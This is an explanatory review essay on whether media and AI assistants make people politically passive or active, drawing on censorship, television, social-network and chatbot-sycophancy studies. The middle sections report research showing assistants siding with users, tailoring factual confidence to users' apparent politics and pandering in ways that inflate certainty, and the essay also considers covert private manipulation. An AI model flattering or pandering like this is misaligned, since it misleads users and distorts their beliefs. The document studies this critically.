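The government's censorship follows a similar logic. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews research showing that censors give priority to removing posts that could help people act together and often leave other criticism alone. Later studies found that censors also remove challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule, even when nobody is calling for a protest. A citizen may therefore be free to complain about a hospital or a local official, but not to gather other people with the same complaint. An assistant would do something similar if it agreed with a tenant about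 the mould but kept her from finding the other tenants.

These studies show what the Chinese government does and partly why, but not that it works. King and colleagues counted posts, not the protests that might have taken place without those posts. In May 2026, Talgatova judged that the field still had no settled understanding of how information control affects public opinion or the survival of governments in the long run.

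Chen and Yang came closer to measuring an effect on citizens in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Between 2015 and 2017, they gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free software to bypass censorship. About 1,400 students took part, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and those who did hardly ever visited blocked news sites. Free access alone had almost no effect on what students knew about politics.

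Some of the students also got temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with small cash prizes. They kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and they came to know more, trust the government less and feel more pessimistic about the economy. They had apparently been avoiding politics because they had little idea of what they were missing, rather than out of any deep dislike of it. Their knowledge spread only slightly to other students. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who think about censorship should consider the demand for information as well as its supply.

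This experiment is the strongest evidence against the narcotizing dysfunction as Lazarsfeld and Merton described it, because the better-informed students did not become satisfied and inactive. It did not show them becoming activists either. One of the clearest changes was that more of them planned to leave China, which would leave fewer discontented people in the country.

### Networks that connect people

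The media discussed so far deliver material to an audience, but social networks also let its members talk to each other, and the evidence on them leans towards mobilisation. VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, started among students at Saint Petersburg State University, who brought in friends from home. It therefore spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in those years. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this variation to study the wave of protests over the parliamentary election of December 2011. A 10% increase in a city's VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%.

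VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry find each other and agree on a time and place. It did not turn people against the government, since cities with more users became, if anything, more supportive of it. There were fewer protests where users were divided between VK and Facebook, which also suggests that the connections mattered more than the content. A medium can thus make a population more satisfied on average and also more likely to protest, because average opinion is a poor guide to what the most determined citizens can organise.

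Social networks appear to matter less in ordinary elections. Before the American election of November 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users with the help of Meta, which owns both platforms. They paid a random part of each group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest to do so for one week. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) reports that people who deactivated for six weeks took part in politics less, almost entirely because they did less online, such as posting about politics, and that turnout hardly changed.

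The experiment also partly tests Lazarsfeld and Merton's idea. If posting about politics made people feel they had done their duty, those who left Facebook should have been more likely to vote, but they were not. The experiment covered only a few weeks before an unusually heated election, when most people had probably already decided whether to vote, and the participants' friends were still on Facebook. The result therefore does not show what American politics would be like if social networks had never existed.

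People can also coordinate without any modern medium. In June 1953, protest spread across East Germany within days, and many historians gave much of the credit to Western radio. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes* (Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, 2018) concluded that social ties had probably played an important part that earlier accounts had missed. A new medium can make such ties easier to use, as VK did, or take up the time in which people would have formed them, as may have happened with the Italian children who joined fewer associations.

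### When each effect dominates

Displacement matters most when a new medium is more enjoyable than the old one and carries less political information. It slowly affects people who were only just interested enough to vote, mainly in contests they would not hear about elsewhere. Someone who never opens a newspaper would probably still hear about a presidential election, but could easily miss a council vote on housing inspections.

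Contentment seems to depend more on what the rest of life is like. Western television mattered a great deal in East Germany partly because there was so little else to do in the evening. Contentment also seems to discourage protest most in quiet times. Once people were leaving the country in large numbers and neighbours were in the streets, enjoying Western television no longer had a visible effect on who protested.

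Media can also change what people hope for, and this is the least predictable effect. Young East Germans who watched Western television became more satisfied on balance, although many scholars had expected the sight of Western shops and holidays to make East Germans demand the same, as it may have done for some. The Beijing students became less satisfied after reading foreign news. That news dealt directly with their own country's problems, while a soap opera gives viewers no particular reason to blame the government for the gap between the characters' lives and their own. Even when expectations rise, people who can leave may prefer that to staying and fighting.

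Easier coordination matters when many people already share a grievance and an event has just brought it to a head, as the disputed election did in Russia. The government also has to leave the network alone, as Russia's largely did in 2011. Without an active grievance, a social network is mostly another form of entertainment. This may be why the same kind of technology seems to reduce political activity in one study and increase it in another, since researchers observe different effects in a quiet year than in a crisis.

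### What carries over to a medium that talks back

An AI assistant can take up an evening as easily as a television can, but it need not leave people ignorant of local politics. Early television had too few hours to cover every race, while an assistant can discuss any council whose records it can find. If the minutes are online, the tenant could learn in a minute how each councillor voted on inspections, but she would have to ask. The Beijing students could read newspapers from around the world and mostly ignored them until someone gave them a reason to look. An assistant that only answers questions may leave an uncurious user just as uninformed, while one that mentions the vote when the tenant complains about mould would give her a reason to look. Assistants could also cause local papers to close if people get their local news from them instead, and then nobody would report on council meetings.

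The evidence on contentment applies less directly to assistants. West German television helped people forget their troubles for a few hours, but it couldn't respond to an individual's grievance as an assistant can. This might make an assistant far more soothing, since it can offer the exact reassurance a person wants. It might also make it less soothing, because a tenant who spends an hour discussing the mould is thinking about it the whole time. Escapism works by changing the subject, as do the Chinese government's fabricated posts. An assistant could do the same in private, when someone first raises a complaint, but we can't tell how well that would work from the television studies or the research on fabricated posts.

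For coordination, an assistant is more like television than VK. It talks to millions of people with similar complaints but doesn't normally put them in touch with each other. In Russia, just dividing users between two networks seems to have reduced protest, and private conversations with an assistant separate users completely. An assistant can still help people organise by naming a tenants' union or drafting a notice for the stairwell, but the user then has to put the notice up. The mobilising effect of social media is therefore a poor guide to what assistants will do by default.

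Private conversations with an assistant would also make manipulation harder to notice. State television broadcast the same false report to everyone, so East Germans who received a Western channel could recognise it as false and discuss it the next day. Two neighbours who ask an assistant about the same council may get different answers, and neither will see the other's. They could compare answers or try a rival assistant, but they would first need some reason to be suspicious.

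The narcotizing dysfunction may apply better to assistants than it did to newspapers. Someone who has spent the evening planning a campaign with an assistant and has finished a letter of complaint may well feel they have done something, even if they never send it. The 2020 experiment found no sign that political activity on social media was replacing voting, but unlike an unsent letter, a post reaches other people, who may reply or turn up. On the other hand, having the letter ready makes it much easier to send.

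Timing may be the hardest problem. American television reduced turnout by an amount too small to notice in any one year, and the Italian effect on political interest appeared only in adults who had been exposed as young children. A chatbot experiment that lasts a few weeks could miss effects like these. Researchers also cannot easily repeat the natural experiments, because AI assistants reached most countries almost at once and mountains do not block them as they blocked some television signals. Children who were under ten when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 will not start turning 18 until the end of 2030.

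## How far do assistants agree with users about politics, and what does that do to their views?

Assistants tend to side with whoever is talking to them. The effect on people's opinions is less clear. In some experiments, agreement made people more extreme and more certain, while in another, an ordinary assistant brought people with opposing leanings closer together.

### How often assistants take the user's side

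Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and more than 6,500 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They also had human answers to the requests for advice, taken from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columns.

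A paper published in *Science* in March 2026 reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a clear side, while people did so in 39%. That is a gap of 48 points, but the models endorsed users more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, compared with zero for the forum by definition. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which the paper gives no human figure. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

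These percentages also leave out most of the replies. Between 57% and 86% of the models' answers to requests for advice took no clear side, depending on the model, as did about 68% of the human answers. When those are counted, GPT-5 clearly endorsed the user in 39% of its replies, compared with 12% for people, while two small models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. In general, assistants side with users much more often than people do, but they don't do so in nearly every reply.

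Unlike the work above, *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) looked at politics. It tested ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Another AI model played the user, taking on one of five political identities, from progressive activist to right-wing populist, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. This simulated user argued for its views without stating its ideology, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times.

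*AI Pandering* measured how chatbots responded to simulated users in three ways. The first was which news sources they recommended. Conservative personas got more conservative outlets and liberal personas got more liberal ones, and Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did. The other two measured agreement. Simulated users were told to end the conversation with one codeword if they had won the chatbot over and another if they had given up, and the study also compared the wording of the two sides. The paper found that the chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60–90% of conversations.

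The third measure was how confidently the chatbots stated facts. After each conversation, the researchers asked questions with fixed wording, such as how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 American elections were secure. The answers varied with the persona. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative personas only 60–70% of the time. Otherwise, it tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Its answers did not change with the persona on whether vaccines do more harm than good, or on the main cause of global warming. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt most where a question leaves room to hedge. The tenant's question about why the council stopped inspecting flats leaves plenty of room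 to do so.

These results probably exaggerate what happens to ordinary users, because the simulated users argued more clearly and consistently than most people do and decided for themselves when they had won. Bisbee and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. The results also depend on the measure used. They report that the chatbots adapted most to confrontational users, yet those users declared victory less often than sympathetic ones, perhaps because a quarrelsome persona is harder to satisfy.

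The same pattern appears, more weakly, with real people. Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 for entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant", and left out users who had asked for a partisan essay. When a user's score rose by one point, the chatbot's rose by about 0.32. Adopting someone's vocabulary is a mild form of agreement and may sometimes be just politeness, but the chatbot did it with very little information about these users' views.

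### Encouragement to act

In the same audit, Bisbee and colleagues recorded whether the chatbot encouraged the user to take action, which bears directly on the worry about passivity. ChatGPT did so, at least implicitly, in 66–99% of conversations, depending on the user's ideology and tone. It did so more with ideologically extreme and confrontational personas, and this pattern was even clearer with Grok.

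The count can't show how often a chatbot urged someone to join a protest rather than hinting that they should get involved, because it includes implicit encouragement. The personas were also unusually political, and two of the five were activists from the start. But a chatbot that had learned to keep people quiet would be unlikely to behave like this. For users who arrive angry and talk about politics, the audit supports the earlier suspicion that an unsteered assistant agrees with rebels too. We can't infer from it what the same chatbots would say to someone who arrives tired and resigned.

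### What agreement does to opinions

The most direct evidence on political opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how much they supported a policy, such as gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them made their views less extreme and less certain.

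People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbot and chose it when they could. They thought it was unbiased but rated the chatbot that disagreed with them as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbot also made them more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Rathje and colleagues also found that a flattering chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme and more certain, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same advice in a warm, friendly style and in a neutral, machine-like one, the style made no measurable difference to how right people thought they were. Validation or warmth alone may therefore have little effect on political opinions. An assistant could give both sides of the argument about the council, or quote only the donor lists, in either a cheerful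 or a dry tone.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues concerned personal conflicts, but they show how strongly endorsement can affect people's belief that they are right. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. People who received support rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

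Whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply made no difference to these judgements, even though they trusted the AI less. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were affected more. This is a concern for politics if users tend to see an agreeable chatbot as unbiased.

In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The 25% difference is therefore between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong, and either reply could have caused it. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Users may likewise think an assistant endorses a rent strike if it helps with one without comment.

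### How confidence can rise without new evidence

Agreement can make even a careful person too confident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse what happens when someone reasons properly from replies that an assistant has slanted towards what they already believe. In their opening example, a chatbot will probably say yes if you ask whether films are getting longer, and also if you ask whether they are getting shorter.

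A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that landlords' donations explain why the council stopped its inspections. She asks an assistant, and it agrees. She assumes it would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% if she were wrong, so its agreement should double the odds that she is right. That takes the odds from 3:2 to 3:1, which makes her 75% sure. She then asks from two other angles, and it agrees both times. Because she treats each answer as separate evidence, her confidence rises to 86% and then to 92%.

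If the assistant would have agreed with her regardless, its replies gave her no evidence about the council, and she should still be 60% sure. She did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the assistant chooses its answers. This could have happened without the assistant saying anything false, since it could have listed real donations each time and never mentioned that the council had also halved its inspection budget.

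This process can reinforce itself. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version of the idea, and the assistant agrees with that too. In the model, even an ideal reasoner, who updates perfectly on each piece of evidence, could spiral into a false belief.

These are models of what could happen, and their results depend on how much the user trusts the assistant. A tenant who knew that the assistant agreed with everybody would ignore its agreement and stay at 60%.

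### When a sycophantic assistant brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether ordinary AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. About 1,500 American adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30. The tasks ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger, and one asked how much people would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for a few minutes to a chatbot, which was either meant to resemble ChatGPT or told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

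The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning, and in every task it agreed with and flattered people more than it contradicted or criticised them. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

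The more sycophantic version raised supporting arguments 77% of the time and left the gap about as wide as it was without any AI. Sycophancy therefore worked against agreement between people, but Conlon and Schwardmann think the information the ordinary chatbot provided outweighed this effect. People using the ordinary chatbot gave more accurate answers in tasks with a correct answer, and opinions moved closer together when it mentioned more facts and more opposing arguments. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which again suggests that an assistant's pleasant manner matters less than what it includes and leaves out.

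They also tested 102 other models for signs that the problem would get worse. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024, and none was as sycophantic as the experiment's exaggerated version. Users found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People preferred flattery in the other experiments, but the alternative there was a chatbot that challenged or condemned them. People seem to like agreement up to a point that existing assistants may already have reached.

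Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes a Financial Times analysis in which the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the most popular chatbots against tens of thousands of real answers to questions about policy and society. Here too, every major chatbot nudged people towards more moderate views. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts. A committed conservative would therefore hear something more moderate from any of them, but someone in the middle would get a slight push to the right or left depending on the chatbot.

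### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made users' views more extreme. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of that work, the effects came from chatbots the researchers had made especially agreeable or disagreeable, and standard models had no effect on political attitudes. On present evidence, a short conversation about politics with an ordinary assistant probably doesn't make the average user more extreme.

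Standard assistants may flatter people more when they describe a quarrel than when they ask how to invest their savings. When Cheng and colleagues gave their participants' conversations about personal conflicts to the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models endorsed the user about as often as the chatbot that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. In the decision tasks, that chatbot was much more sycophantic than any normal product. A tenant who asks how council inspections work may get useful facts, but if she tells a story in which the council has wronged her, the assistant may simply take her side.

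How much people have left to learn might also matter. Most participants had probably never thought about the best way to divide a budget between two invented goods, but they had heard plenty about gun control. A few new facts could change a decision about the budget, while on gun control a chatbot mostly adds arguments for one side. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of taste. They accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identities, which few of their tasks involved.

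People may also take an assistant's tendency to flatter into account. Suppose the tenant knows that her assistant would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 70% of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only from 60% to 66%, while its disagreement should lower it to 33%. A biased adviser can still be useful to someone who knows about the bias, and its rare objections are especially informative. Conlon and Schwardmann propose an explanation of this kind and found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users.

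This result is hard to reconcile with the people who thought a sycophantic chatbot was unbiased. They may have discounted its praise a little without recognising its slant, or users may correct for ordinary flattery but fail to notice an unusual amount. Neither experiment settles the matter. Users are least likely to correct by the right amount if a company changes how agreeable its assistant is without telling them, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

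An assistant can pander to everyone and still be more moderate than most of the people it talks to. For example, on a scale of political opinion from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, an assistant might start at −1 and move 60% of the way towards each user. Someone at +8 would then hear a view of about +4, and someone at −8 would hear one of about −5. The two users get very different answers, as the audit of ChatGPT and Grok found, yet each hears something milder than their own opinion, as the Financial Times analysis found. A user who notices that the reply is milder may be drawn towards it, while one who mainly notices the agreement may take it as proof that a well-informed adviser is on their side.

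Most of these conversations lasted only minutes, and longer ones could turn out differently. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' wording moved modestly closer to the user's as a conversation continued. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a test of conversations on extremist themes in which the average risk score of mainstream models' replies rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. Claude was the main exception, because it challenged the user's framing and suggested that the user talk to people they trusted. The test scored replies and did not follow real users, but it suggests that the people most at risk of becoming extreme may differ from the average users described in most experiments.

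### Certainty, moderation and political action

People can become more certain without becoming more extreme. In the decision tasks, people who used the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leaning and also became more confident that they had chosen well. The tenant might start by suspecting that landlords had bought the whole council, and end up quite sure that two councillors had acted improperly and that the rest had run out of money. She would hold a milder view more firmly, and might have a better idea of whom to complain to.

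If assistants mainly make people more certain, those who already believe they should act politically would probably do so more, because they would have fewer doubts. They might also be less willing to compromise. But certainty can keep people from voting if they are sure it is pointless. None of these studies counted how many users were angry about politics and how many were resigned when they talked to their assistants.

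Moderation would probably have a different effect. A person who comes to see the other side's point may have less reason to march, although they could still vote, sign a petition or write to an official. Someone who moderates after learning something that makes their grievance smaller has not become quiescent. It is more worrying if an assistant makes a well-founded complaint seem excessive. If millions of people shifted towards the same assistant's idea of the centre, there might be less dissent without anyone being soothed or silenced. The contrast between Grok and its rivals shows that this centre differs from product to product, and a company could move it.

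None of these studies measured political participation, so they cannot show which effect on political action is larger. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would apologise, Rathje and colleagues asked about opinions, and Bisbee and colleagues recorded what chatbots said to simulated users. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involves voting, but only in a game where participants decide whether to pay 30 cents to vote alongside two computerised voters for a policy that would earn them $2.

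## Does being soothed or agreed with make people less willing to act?

People who feel calmer about politics tend to do slightly less about it, but deliberately calming people in experiments did not clearly reduce the political action they planned to take. Agreement may reinforce anger and moral certainty, which usually make people more willing to act. An assistant's effect therefore depends heavily on what its reply contains besides comfort.

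### What moves people to act together

Hardship alone is a poor predictor of who will protest. A study of American servicemen published in 1949 found that military policemen, who waited a long time for promotion, were more satisfied than airmen, who were promoted quickly. The policemen did not compare themselves with the airmen, so they did not feel deprived.

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 samples of people from earlier research and found three predictors of collective action: a sense of injustice (a correlation of .35), a belief that acting together will work, which psychologists call efficacy (.34), and identification with the group (.38). A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. As an example of a .35 correlation, suppose that half of a city's tenants feel wronged and that half of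 all its tenants act. About two-thirds of those who feel wronged would act, compared with one-third of the rest.

Those figures slightly overstate the support for the theory, because many of the studies measured support for protests or plans to join them. The correlations with what people had actually done were lower, between .21 and .30. Most of the research on calming also relies on people's intentions, so it should be read with the same caution.

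Anger and resentment about an injustice correlated more strongly with collective action (.49) than judgements that something was unfair (.34). A comforting reply could therefore weaken the tenant's main reason to act without changing her opinion of the council. Comfort should matter most when a particular event has caused the anger, such as the council's decision to stop inspections. For disadvantages built into society, a sense of injustice and the belief that action could work predicted action less well, but group identity predicted it equally well in both cases.

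An endorsing reply would probably strengthen the sense of injustice. It could also strengthen moral conviction, the belief that a cause is a matter of right and wrong. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026) lists moral conviction as a core motive alongside the original three. Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain is consistent with this. But endorsement can strengthen one motive and weaken another. If an assistant agrees that landlords have bought every councillor, the tenant may become angrier and also conclude that complaining is pointless. Neither comfort nor endorsement does much to strengthen group identity unless the reply mentions other tenants.

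Comfort may also compete with protest more directly. *Moved by Social Justice* describes a model in which collective action is a way of coping with disadvantage, either by acting on anger or by solving the problem. If the tenant can cope by talking to an assistant every evening, she may have less need to protest.

### Calming people about politics

The closest research to the question of soothing chatbots is on reappraisal, a common way of managing emotions. People who reappraise a situation change how they think about it so that it upsets them less. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. In all six samples, people who reappraised more, or more successfully, reported or planned less political action. In the four samples that watched news footage of Donald Trump,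 the correlations ranged from −.13 to −.28.

These correlations don't show that calming down caused people to do less. Someone who cares only mildly about politics will find it easier to calm down and will also be less likely to volunteer. Ford and colleagues controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and social class, but people who match on all four can still differ greatly in how much they care about politics.

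Their last two studies were experiments, with about 300 people in each. Half the participants received instructions to reappraise before they watched a two-minute film about Trump's first 100 days in office. The instructions suggested thinking, for example, that American democracy was resilient, or that this period would look like "a blip" in 20 years. The other half received instructions to let themselves feel whatever the film made them feel. Participants then said how much they planned to take actions such as protesting, donating and contacting representatives by the end of the year.

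Reappraisal calmed people, lowering negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it did not reduce their plans to act. On a scale from 0 to 88, planned action averaged 16.5 after reappraisal and 14.9 without it in the first experiment, and 16.9 and 16.6 in the second. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that calming reduced action indirectly. Reappraisal reduced negative emotion, and participants who felt less negative emotion planned to do less. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives an expected fall in planned action of 0.09 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second. They suggest that something else cancelled out this fall. Perhaps some people disliked being told to calm down and became more determined, or wanted to prove that they were still active citizens.

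The weak point in this argument is the second link, from feeling upset to planning to act, which is still only a correlation. Ford and colleagues randomly assigned the calming instructions but could not randomly assign who felt upset. People who care deeply about politics would feel worse after the film and plan to do more whatever their instructions. On the other hand, each experiment had only about 150 people per group, too few to rule out a drop as small as 0.09. The fairest reading is that reappraisal clearly made people feel better and may have reduced action slightly or not at all.

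Like the participants in these experiments, people using an assistant get the calming thought from outside, and some may resist it. The tenant might be furious to hear that her mould will seem minor in 20 years. But a user who chose to go to an assistant for comfort would probably resist less than someone following a researcher's instructions.

*The Political is Personal* (Ford and Feinberg, 2023) also reports two diary studies of everyday life, which followed 198 Americans for two weeks and 811 for three. The studies first appeared in a preprint (Feinberg and Ford, 2020). Each day, participants named a political event they had been thinking about and said how they had handled their feelings. In the larger study, on days when people were one point more successful than usual at reappraising, their motivation to act was 0.02 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6. When they were one point more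 successful than usual at distracting themselves, it was 0.03 points lower. The drops in the smaller study were larger but still slight, at 0.07 for reappraising and 0.10 for distraction. Motivation in the larger study could not have fallen much, however, because it averaged only about half a point out of six.

If people calmed themselves every day for years, tiny daily effects could add up, or they could fade as people got used to it. Three weeks of diaries are too short to show which would happen.

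The most useful finding for judging assistants is about acceptance, which means letting an emotion be there without trying to change it. In the larger diary study, people had slightly better psychological well-being and no measurable loss of motivation on days when they practiced acceptance more successfully. Ford and Feinberg then ran an experiment in which 1,277 people watched political television using reappraisal, distraction, acceptance or no strategy. Compared with no strategy, the estimated loss of motivation through reduced anger was 0.17 points for reappraisal and 0.22 for distraction, but only 0.04 for acceptance. These estimates are also indirect and have the same weakness as the earlier ones. In University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, Ford recommends acceptance to people who want to stay politically engaged, describing it as viewing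 emotions as a valid and natural response to stress.

Acceptance is very close to emotional validation. An assistant that tells the tenant "anyone would be angry about this" encourages her to accept her anger, one that says the problem will pass encourages reappraisal, and one that suggests a film encourages distraction. All three replies would sound kind, but the first seems least likely to reduce her motivation, perhaps partly because acceptance doesn't remove much anger. In the diaries, it made no measurable difference to people's negative emotions. It is also easier to accept a feeling on your own than to be talked into it, and these studies did not test whether reassurance from another person or an assistant has the same effect.

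### Making an unfair arrangement seem fair

People can also lose their anger because they come to think that nothing unjust has happened. In psychology, system justification is the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate. In the first study in *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification*, by Cheryl Wakslak and colleagues (2007), people who believed more strongly that the system was fair felt less moral outrage and guilt, and were less supportive of helping the disadvantaged.

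In their second study, half the participants read rags-to-riches stories, which imply that anyone can succeed, and half read about the suffering of innocent victims. The first group felt less outrage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NYU Study Shows Diminished Sense of Moral Outrage Key to Maintaining View*. They were also less willing to help the disadvantaged, which was explained by their lower outrage rather than a general improvement in mood.

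It is hard to know how much of the difference arose because success stories lowered outrage and how much because stories of innocent victims raised it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments have the same problem, because they compared chatbots that supported users with chatbots that condemned them. The participants here were also judging whether to help other people, and someone with mould in her own flat may be harder to persuade that things are fair.

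The result suggests that comforting success stories deserve more suspicion than sympathy does. An assistant might tell the tenant about a family who started in a damp flat, saved hard and now own a house. The story could be true and encouraging, but it makes bad housing seem like a stage that people get through by their own efforts. If outrage matters more than general unhappiness, this story would do more to keep her from acting than relieving her worry or sadness would. The evidence that outrage matters more is mixed, since Ford and colleagues found much the same pattern for anger as for other negative emotions.

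Praise might also reduce blame by easing guilt. *A Cleansing Fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017) describes earlier research in which reminding people of the harm they had done to the environment made them readier to blame corporations. Affirming their sense of being moral removed this extra blame. The tenant may suspect that she caused some of the mould by drying clothes indoors, and blame the council partly to ease her guilt. An assistant that calls her a wonderful mother could then soften her anger at the council. But most of her anger probably comes from her son's cough, and praise would not reduce that anger. Telling her that the mould isn't her fault may even lead her to ask whose fault it is.

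### Friendly contact with the more powerful side

Critics of efforts to bring together rich and poor, or majorities and minorities, have long suspected that friendliness makes the weaker side passive. Tamar Saguy and colleagues tested this idea in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). They assigned people to groups with more or less power and had the groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group expected fairer treatment from the other side after discussing what they had in common than after discussing differences, and a group that expects fair treatment has less reason to organise.

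Later research suggests that the effect is small, if it exists. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies covering 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. More contact with the advantaged group was associated with less collective action, but the correlation was only −.06. In the imaginary city where half the tenants act, 47% of those with more contact would act, compared with 53% of those with less. Depending on the outcome, between a quarter and just over a third of the studies found the opposite link. Contact can show people what they are missing. For example, Inuit who had more exposure to other Canadians perceived more discrimination than those who lived in relative isolation.

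Reimer and Sengupta also found a different explanation for the average result. People who have many pleasant encounters with the advantaged group tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, and unpleasant encounters make people more willing to act. Once the analysis accounted for unpleasant contact, pleasant contact was no longer linked to collective action. So friendliness itself may not make people less willing to act.

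We can learn little from this research about ordinary assistants, because they are not members of a more powerful group. Reimer and Sengupta also left out parasocial contact, the one-sided kind that people have with television characters. The comparison fits better if the council puts a friendly chatbot in charge of complaints. The tenant would then never meet the bored official who rolls his eyes at her photographs of the mould, and that meeting might have sent her to the tenants' union. The chatbot could have this effect without flattering her, just by replacing a rude official.

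Replacing rude officials is usually an improvement, but it becomes a problem if the council becomes more polite and still does nothing about the mould. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite research showing that people react less strongly to a bad outcome when the authorities have followed a fair procedure. A chatbot that answers at once, apologises and issues a case number could give the appearance of a fair procedure.

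### Turning a shared problem into a personal one

In *Control and Consolation in American Culture and Politics* (1998), the communication scholar Dana Cloud argued that the language of therapy can present conflicts over war, work or inequality as matters of private feeling, so that people try to cope and heal instead of trying to change the cause. One of Cloud's examples was American news coverage of the 1991 Gulf War, which gave much attention to how soldiers' families were coping. That coverage encouraged viewers to support the families, which almost everyone agreed on, and left less room for argument about the war.

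Cloud's evidence is mainly close readings of public language, so it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have protested. But psychological research on collective action gives the argument some support. Van Zomeren and colleagues report that people who feel worse off than other individuals are less likely to take collective action than people who feel that their group is worse off than another. Feeling personally worse off also harms people's well-being. The tenant might compare her flat with her sister's and feel unlucky. If she instead learns that the council inspects owner-occupied streets more often than rented ones, she might feel that it has wronged tenants as a group, which gives her a reason to talk to the neighbours.

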